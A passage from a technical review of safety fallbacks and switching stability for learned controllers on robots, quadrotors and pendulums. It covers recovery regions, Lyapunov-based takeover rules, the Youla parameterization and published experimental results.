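The delivery robot that Jäger and colleagues described in 2025 uses a timer. Its fallback, pure pursuit, steers toward a point on the path one metre ahead and drives at half a metre per second. The team found its recovery region by simulating 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths, about 1.19 million runs in total. They counted the robot as recovered once it had stayed within 10 cm of the path for 1.5 seconds.

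From some starting states, the robot oscillated around the path. Those states did not meet this criterion, which limited the size of the region. From the states inside the region, the robot never strayed more than 68.1 cm from the path. The robot can travel 5 cm in one control period, so the takeover rule uses 5 cm less, or 63.1 cm.

The slowest recovery from any state in the region took 12.45 seconds, which Jäger and colleagues used as the waiting time. They call it a dwell time, but the dwell-time theorems use a different quantity, based on comparing the Lyapunov functions of two stable modes. The calculation here does not use the learned policy at all. The timer ensures only that the robot is back near the path when the policy resumes. It therefore serves the same purpose as waiting for the robot to return to a small set, but does not check that the robot has arrived there.

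They trained one policy fully and stopped the training of another early, so that it would make dangerous mistakes. Each controller drove 30 simulated runs on a square track with sharp corners:

| Controller on the square track | Largest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained policy alone | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Fully trained policy with fallback | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
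| Undertrained policy alone | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Undertrained policy with fallback | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |

The architecture kept both policies within the one-metre limit, which neither managed alone. But the fully trained policy with the fallback was no faster than the fallback by itself, and it strayed farther from the path. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to the small region and the long timer. On a smoothly curving track, where the fully trained policy almost never needed the fallback, the combination was almost as fast as the policy alone.

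The largest deviation with the undertrained policy, 94 cm, is also well above the 68 cm predicted by the simulations. The random paths had not included corners as sharp as those on the track. A region based on sampled cases can be wrong in cases nobody sampled, and here the error fit within the 32 cm of sidewalk beyond the predicted deviation. The undertrained policy also ran with its fallback on a real robot.

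### Several fallbacks and computed regions

In 2026, Jäger and colleagues replaced most parts of this design. Their fallback is a set of controllers, each with a region computed by reachability analysis, and a test on the state replaces the timer.

Each region depends on how sharply the path curves, so the method divides the possible curvatures into narrow ranges. For each fallback, it first finds an ellipse x'Px ≤ c around the path in which the fallback is stable at every curvature. The proof uses contraction, meaning that neighbouring trajectories approach each other in a distance defined by P.

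The algorithm then divides the surrounding states into cells. For each cell and curvature range, it computes a tube that contains every possible trajectory over the next 3.5 seconds. If the tube stays within one metre of the path and ends up inside the ellipse, the cell belongs to the region. Otherwise the algorithm splits the cell and tries again. The calculation takes about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop, but the robot only has to look up the result while driving. It uses the states that are safe for all the curvatures it may meet during a recovery, so on a gentle bend it can ignore the restrictions that sharp bends would impose.

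Three rules govern the switching:

- The policy may act as long as at least one fallback could recover from the predicted next state. If none could, the last one that qualified takes over.
- During a recovery, control may pass to another fallback only if its longest recovery time is shorter. The list of fallbacks is finite, so this can happen only a few times per recovery.
- The policy resumes when x'Px ≤ αc, where P and c belong to the active fallback and α is a fraction that provides hysteresis.

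They chose two fallbacks from 24 candidates, a slow one at 1 m/s with a large recovery region and a fast one at 1.5 m/s with a smaller region. In simulations that used the same equations as the proofs, they reversed the active controller's steering for three seconds. None of the 4,000 runs strayed more than one metre from the path. When both fallbacks were available, one took over at an average of 44 cm from the path, compared with 41 cm for the slow fallback alone and 39 cm for the fast one alone. Recovery took about 2.5 seconds on average and always less than 4.5 seconds.

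The real robot behaved differently. Its wheels slip and its motors take time to respond, and the equations include neither effect. The remedy was to predict farther ahead than one control period of 0.05 seconds, so that the takeover comes earlier. The table shows the largest distance from the path on circles of three different curvatures, again with deliberate steering faults:

| Prediction horizon | Slow fallback | Fast fallback | Both |
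|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.4 m | 9.5 m | 10.8 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.7 m | 2.3 m | 2.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The proof requires only a one-step prediction, but with one step the robot strayed more than 11 metres. With a half-second prediction, each fallback was safe alone, but using both together broke the limit three times in 35 takeovers on two of the circles. Jäger and colleagues attribute these failures to switching directly to the fast fallback during a recovery. Combining the fallbacks enlarged the recovery region in theory but made the real system slightly less safe at this setting. The prediction horizon that worked was found by trial and error, not derived from the proof.

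In the final experiment, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver drove the robot on an urban test track, with a horizon of 0.6 seconds. In three runs the robot stayed within 41 cm of the path, and the fallbacks intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds.

### Does a common Lyapunov function replace the timer?

Jäger and colleagues justify dropping the timer with a theorem. They argue that the matrix P provides a common Lyapunov function, so the system is stable under arbitrary switching inside the ellipse and needs no dwell time there.

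The function covers fewer modes than this argument needs. The algorithm that computes P takes a single fallback as its input and checks it at every curvature, so the modes that share the function are the loops of that one fallback on differently curved paths. The other fallback has its own matrix, and the calculation does not include the learned policy, which is a neural network. P guarantees stability when the path's curvature changes in any order and at any speed while that one fallback is driving, but not when control switches between the fallback and the learned policy.

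That would require x'Px to fall under the network as well, at every state in the ellipse. This requirement matters in the spring example, where V never rises under the stiff controller and the soft controller is stable by itself, but returning control at 90% of the region's level makes the mass oscillate forever. In the robot simulations, returning control at 80%, 90% or 100% of the ellipse's level made no systematic difference to the distance from the path under repeated faults, but those runs did not test whether the switching eventually stops.

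The conclusion about the timer still holds for the one-metre limit. The takeover rule enforces that limit however often control switches, provided that the predictions are accurate. But whether the robot settles on the path under the combined controller depends on the network, and the experiments with it are encouraging but don't prove that the robot will settle.

### Designing the fallback for a deadline

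A fallback may be safe and still take too long. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, let the designer set a deadline. The inputs are a safe region, a smaller preferred region in which the learned policy normally works, and the number k of control steps allowed for a recovery. Let d₁ be the shortest distance from the target to the edge of the preferred region, and d₂ the longest distance to the edge of the safe region. The fallback's quadratic function must then fall in each step by at least the fraction

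α = 1 - (d₁/d₂)^(2/k).

After k steps the function has fallen to (d₁/d₂)² of its starting value, and its ellipse has shrunk to d₁/d₂ of its original size in every direction. The original ellipse lies within a distance d₂ of the target, so the shrunken one lies within d₁ and inside the preferred region. If d₁ is half of d₂ and k is 100, the function must fall by 1.4% per step.

By the same reasoning, the spring's fallback needs almost three times as much friction to bring V from 18 to 4.5 within 5 seconds instead of 14. The decay rate must be ln(4)/5, or about 0.28 per second.

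Adhikary and Dey compute the controller and its largest safe ellipse together. The conditions multiply the gain K by the matrix Q, which would make the problem hard, so the program solves for Q and the product KQ to make the conditions linear. The barrier is the function V - c, which is negative inside the ellipse and zero on its edge. The published conditions do not limit the motor's force, so a designer would have to add the condition on KQK' given earlier.

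They repeat the calculation for control periods between 20 and 300 milliseconds, so that a busy computer can switch to a fallback that runs less often. In simulations of an aircraft's pitch and an inverted pendulum, every plotted trajectory returned to the preferred region before the deadline. For the pendulum, eight control periods were workable with a deadline of 2.5 seconds but only three with 2 seconds, and with 1 second the safe ellipses were too small to use.

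Two steps in the argument need more support. When control passes from one fallback to another, the newly active function may have a higher value than the previous one. The proof of the deadline adds up the decreases between switches but leaves out these jumps. The return condition also relies on the primary controller being stable in the preferred region. If that controller is a neural network that pushes the state outward at the region's edge, the system could switch every few control periods, since the rule only requires each fallback to run for at least two periods.

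### A backup that fails its own test

All these designs rely on the fallback, and its proof may no longer hold when the equations are implemented on a digital controller. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. Its learned policy chooses a command and how long to hold it before measuring the state again, which reduces communication. A safety layer predicts the machine's tilt at the end of that time. If the predicted tilt exceeds a threshold, a backup controller replaces the command with its own and holds it for the shortest allowed time. The backup is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller that minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and inputs. The policy can resume at the next step, so takeover and return use the same test.

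If the backup holds its command for a fixed time, a matrix M carries the state from the start of that time to the end. The function x'Px never rises from one step to the next exactly when

P - M'PM

has no negative eigenvalue. Three simulated machines passed this test: an inverted pendulum, a pole on a cart and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. A full quadrotor with 12 state variables failed. Its shortest holding time is 0.04 seconds, and M then has a spectral radius of 1.19. Although the regulator is stable when it acts continuously, under this sampling some deviations would grow by 19% per step and double about every 0.16 seconds. The limit lies near 0.037 seconds, so sampling slightly faster or redesigning the regulator for the longer step would be enough to restore stability.

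Haroon and colleagues kept the slower setting to see how the learned policy would do without a certified backup. The policy never triggered the backup while flying the simulated quadrotor, even when they changed the mass by 30%. It held each command for 0.3 seconds on average. When the regulator had to hold its commands that long, it crashed in 0.39 seconds. These flights are good evidence for the policy, but they never tested the backup. In an emergency, the quadrotor would have depended on a controller that is unstable at that sampling rate.

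The three certified machines have a subtler weakness, because their safety layer compares one angle with a threshold, and the states below that threshold are not a sublevel set of x'Px. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that x'Px can fall while the angle grows. Similarly, the spring's mass can leave its track while the fallback is braking. To keep the angle within its limit, the safety layer would have to compare x'Px with a suitable level, as the spring's module does with V.

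## Designing controllers that can be switched freely

The safeguards so far restrict when control may pass between existing controllers. A designer can instead build the controllers so that no switching signal can cause instability. In *Switching Between Stabilizing Controllers*, Hespanha and Morse (2002) proved that this is always possible for a linear plant (the machine itself, without its controller) and any finite set of linear controllers that each stabilize it. The redesign changes the controllers' internal workings but not how each one responds to measurements.

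### Choosing what a controller remembers

A controller can have a state, such as a running total of past errors. Engineers often describe a linear controller by its transfer function, the ratio of its output to its input for signals of the form e^(st). This determines how the controller responds when it starts from rest. Many different sets of internal equations, called realizations, have the same transfer function. With a single controller, the choice of realization affects only the first moments of operation, but in a switched system it also affects what a controller does each time it takes over.

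The spring's two controllers have no internal state, but a designer can add one. Let the stiff controller be the fallback and the soft one the policy. The policy's force is the fallback's force plus an extra force w:

u = -4x - 0.1v + w, with w = 3x.

Computing w directly from x gives the controllers that diverged. The method of Hespanha and Morse computes it in three steps.

1. The computer simulates a copy of the mass under the fallback, starting at rest at the target. The copy's position m has the acceleration -4m - 0.1dm/dt + w. The real mass and the copy respond to w in the same way, so w cancels in the difference e = x - m. This difference moves as the mass would have moved under the fallback alone, whatever w does.
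2. A filter computes a variable z with the acceleration -z - 0.1dz/dt + 3e. The sum y = e + z then has the acceleration -y - 0.1dy/dt, so y is the position the mass would have had if the soft controller had been active from the start.
3. The extra force is w = 3y while the policy is active and w = 0 while the fallback is. The copy and the filter run all the time.

Until the first switch, y equals x and the policy behaves exactly like the original soft controller. Switching then affects x but not y, which decays to zero whatever the switching signal. The extra force therefore decays to zero too, and the fallback brings the mass to the target.

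If a mass leaves the target at speed 1, its distance from the target at time t is at most about (0.5 + 1.5t)e^(-0.05t) for every switching signal. This bound never exceeds 11.3. If the controllers switch at the same times as under the diverging rule, the mass swings out to only about 1.4. After ten half cycles its speed is at most about 0.1, whereas with the original controllers it would have crossed the target at a speed of 321.

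The difference appears at the first return to the policy, after 2.32 seconds, when the mass crosses the target at speed 1.78. The original soft controller applies a force of only 0.18 there, while the new one applies 2.14 against the motion because y is still 0.65.

### The Youla parameterization

The filter in this example belongs to a general family. Suppose a stable plant has the transfer function H and a controller has the transfer function K, acting on the target value minus the measurement. Define

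S = K/(1 + KH), so that K = S/(1 - HS).

The controller K stabilizes the plant exactly when S is stable. Every stabilizing controller therefore corresponds to a stable filter, and every stable filter gives a stabilizing controller. This correspondence is the Youla parameterization, named after the engineer Dante Youla. In the spring example the plant is the mass under the fallback, with H = 1/(s² + 0.1s + 4), and the policy is K = -3. This gives

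S = -3(s² + 0.1s + 4)/(s² + 0.1s + 1),

whose denominator is that of the soft loop. For an unstable plant, the general construction starts from one controller that stabilizes it, as the fallback does here.

The parameterization turns switching between controllers into switching between stable filters, whose input does not depend on the switching. The filters must still be safe to switch. With only a few controllers, the computer can run all their filters side by side and switch between the outputs. Hespanha and Morse instead use one set of state variables for all the filters, so that the controller does not grow with the number of filters. This can be made safe either by resetting the filter's state to zero at each switch or by choosing the variables of each filter so that all the filters share a quadratic Lyapunov function, which is always possible for stable filters. Each filter has a quadratic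 Lyapunov function whose level curves are ellipses (or their counterparts in higher dimensions), and a change of variables can turn them into circles. Making this change separately for each filter gives all the filters the same Lyapunov function.

The same change of variables cannot make switching stable for the original spring. Measuring the stiff loop's state as (2x, v) turns its tall ellipses into near-circles, like those of the soft loop in (x, v). But keeping both numbers unchanged during a switch from soft to stiff would then require the mass to jump to half its distance from the target. A computer can reinterpret its stored numbers in this way, but a mass on a track cannot change position instantly. The counterexamples therefore remain valid, because their entire state is physical and the designer has no coordinates to choose.

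Hespanha and Morse demonstrated the method on the roll angle of an aircraft. One controller was slow but insensitive to measurement noise, and the other was fast but sensitive to it. In a simulation with heavy noise from t = 18 to t = 40, the fast controller ran until t = 22, the slow one until t = 42, and then the fast one again. The switched system responded quickly when the noise was low and rejected much of it when it was high. The switching times did not have to be precise because no choice of times could cause instability.

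### What the extra state costs

The aircraft's plant and its two controllers each have three state variables, and the switchable controller needs nine, which a computer can easily handle. The need for an accurate model is a greater concern, because the controller's copy of the plant cancels the effect of w only if it responds like the real one. Hespanha and Morse point out that exponential stability survives small modelling errors. The theorem does not guarantee stability when the errors are large.

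Performance also suffers after a switch. When the spring's policy takes over again, x and y differ, and their difference takes 14 seconds to halve. While they differ, the mass does not move as it would under the original soft controller. However, the policy's response to a new push exactly matches the original controller's from the moment of the switch.

The choice of base controller matters in a Simplex design. If the fallback is the base, a takeover sets w to zero and applies exactly the force assumed in the recovery proof. If the soft controller were the base, the stiff fallback would need an extra force from a filter. At the first turning point of the diverging rule, it would then pull with a force of only 1.06 instead of 3.71, and the recovery proof would not apply. Even with the fallback as the base, free switching guarantees only stability, so enforcing a position limit still requires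 a recovery region.

*Feedback Stabilization of Switched Systems* (Alves Lima, Della Rossa and Girard, 2026) proves a result that seems to make the added memory unnecessary. The result covers discrete-time linear plants that switch arbitrarily among finitely many modes and whose state is fully measured. If a controller that remembers all past states and modes can stabilize such a plant, so can a controller without memory. The proof assigns to each state the smallest total distance from the target that any controller can guarantee against the worst switching signal. This value is a norm, and a memoryless controller can choose the input that minimizes the norm's worst-case value at the next step.

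Alves Lima and colleagues can choose any feedback law, whereas Hespanha and Morse must preserve the response of every controller in a given set. Using the stiff controller all the time would stabilize the spring without an internal state, but it would discard the policy, and keeping both controllers requires that state.

### Learning among controllers that share a Lyapunov function

The Youla construction starts from controllers already chosen. *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) instead designs the controllers around one Lyapunov function and uses a learning program to choose among them. If every available action either reaches the goal or lowers the function L by at least Δ, the system reaches the goal within L/Δ steps, rounded up. As with any common Lyapunov function, the guarantee holds for any order of choices, so it applies while the program is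 still learning and even when it acts at random.

The main example is a pendulum that must swing upright from hanging at rest. The motor's maximum torque, 0.225, is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the pendulum must swing back and forth to gain energy. With unit mass, length and gravity, the energy is 0 at the start and 2 when the pendulum stands upright at rest. The Lyapunov function L is 2 minus the energy. Two controllers push in the direction of motion, one with full torque and the other with half. Each halves its torque near positions where it would otherwise balance gravity. Both controllers raise the energy by at least a fixed amount per second. Once the energy reaches 2, the motor switches off and the pendulum coasts to the upright position.

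Perkins and Barto compared four sets of actions, doing 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials with each set. The program chose an action every second, and during learning one choice in ten was random. After each learning trial, they tested the current policy without random choices. A trial timed out after 900 steps.

| Available actions | First 10 tests that reached the goal | Mean time, first 10 tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
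|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two energy-raising controllers | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| These two and constant torque either way | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | timed out |
| Constant torque either way | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s | timed out |
| Constant torque and a balancing controller | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s | timed out |

Only the first program reached the goal in every trial, so offering the energy-raising controllers alongside others was not enough to ensure success. Learning still shortened the time to the goal when the choice was restricted to energy-raising controllers, compared with the 24.83 seconds needed when using the full-torque controller throughout.

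The restriction also had a drawback, because the least restricted program was 11% faster. A pendulum gains little energy near a turning point, where it moves slowly. Braking hard, turning around and spending more time at high speed is quicker in the long run, but the first program could not do this because braking lowers the energy. The fourth program also benefited from being able to keep accelerating the pendulum after the energy reached 2.

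### Testing each action against a learned score

Designing controllers around a Lyapunov function requires knowing one. Another approach is to take a finished policy and check its behavior against a learned score while it runs. In a simple version, the policy acts only when the score has improved on its best value so far by a fixed amount, and a fallback controller acts otherwise. If the score is bounded, the policy can act only finitely many times. After that, the fallback runs alone and reaches the goal, even if the score is a poor guide to the machine's behavior.

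Malaniya and colleagues develop this idea in CALF-Wrapper, which uses a critic's estimate to choose between the policy and the fallback. Its predecessor, Critic as a Lyapunov Function, imposed the decrease as a constraint and solved an optimization problem at every step. CALF-Wrapper needs no such optimization, and its use of a random number lets the designer trade performance against reliability in reaching the goal. Malaniya and colleagues prove probability bounds on the settling time. In four simulated tasks, the method performed well and reached the goal in every observed run.

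### Neural policies that are stable for any weights

The Youla parameterization also allows the filter to be a neural network. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) add the network's output to the command of a stabilizing base controller. The network receives what they call a surprise, the difference between the measurement and a model's prediction. It may also receive known signals such as the planned path.

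This input determines whether the addition is safe. If a network receives the spring's velocity v directly and learns to add 0.12v to the stiff controller, the friction term becomes +0.02v and the loop is unstable. If it receives only surprises, and the model is exact, its input consists of outside disturbances that its output cannot influence. A stable network then produces a bounded output, which the base controller can handle.

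The network is a recurrent equilibrium network, whose equations make it contracting (its trajectories approach each other) for every choice of weights. Ordinary gradient training can therefore adjust the weights freely, and the policy is stable throughout training. Barbara and colleagues prove that, for linear plants and for nonlinear plants with a fully measured state, this form includes every controller that makes the loop contracting and limits its sensitivity to inputs. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* (2026) extends the approach to controllers that combine linear feedback with learnable Youla dynamics and are stable near the target.

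In one experiment, Barbara and colleagues trained policies on 100-second runs. Networks that received the raw measurements and added to the same base controller seemed stable for 100 seconds but diverged in longer runs. The networks that received surprises remained stable.

With an exact model and a fully measured state, a decision module could connect and disconnect such a network at any speed, because the base controller would receive only a bounded extra command. To change between two networks, the module could keep both running and switch only their outputs. The guarantee is weaker when the plant is nonlinear and the sensors do not measure its whole state. Barbara and colleagues give an example in which a constant disturbance leads two starting states to different long-run motions, although both motions stay bounded.

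Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, tested the idea on a quadrotor weighing 0.72 kilograms. The base controller tracks a planned path, and the network adds a correction to the acceleration it requests. They trained the network in simulation on 100,000 looping paths, with random pushes of up to 20 newtons. They then compared it with the base controller alone and with a predictive controller that solves an optimization problem at every step. Each test used 30 paths, and the table gives the mean distance from the path, without the crashed flights, followed by the share of crashes:

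| Change to the simulated flight | Base controller | Predictive controller | Base with network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% more air drag | 0.74 m, 7% | 0.73 m, 0% | 0.67 m, 0% |
| Motors 30% slower to respond | 0.49 m, 0% | 0.42 m, 0% | 0.44 m, 0% |
| 30% less mass | 0.71 m, 3% | 0.73 m, 3% | 0.59 m, 0% |
| 30% more mass | 0.89 m, 7% | 0.78 m, 10% | 0.62 m, 0% |
| Push of 10 N | 0.33 m, 0% | 0.29 m, 0% | 0.22 m, 0% |
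| Push of 15 N | 0.65 m, 7% | 0.71 m, 27% | 0.34 m, 3% |

The network also reduced the base controller's error by at least 40% on three paths that required more thrust than the motors could produce. The predictive controller had even lower error on two of them. Computing a command took 0.58 milliseconds, compared with about 3 milliseconds for the predictive controller. On a real quadrotor in strong wind, the network again followed the path most closely.

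The 3% in the last row is one crash in 30 flights, despite the stability proof. The proof assumes that the base controller can withstand any bounded disturbance, but motors with limited thrust cannot guarantee this, and a push of 15 newtons is twice the quadrotor's weight. The proof also assumes an exact model. If the model has the wrong mass, the prediction error depends partly on the network's own commands, which brings back the feedback loop that the design removed. Pries and Ryll note that the designer must then limit how strongly the network can respond to that error, which also limits how much the network can improve on the base controller.
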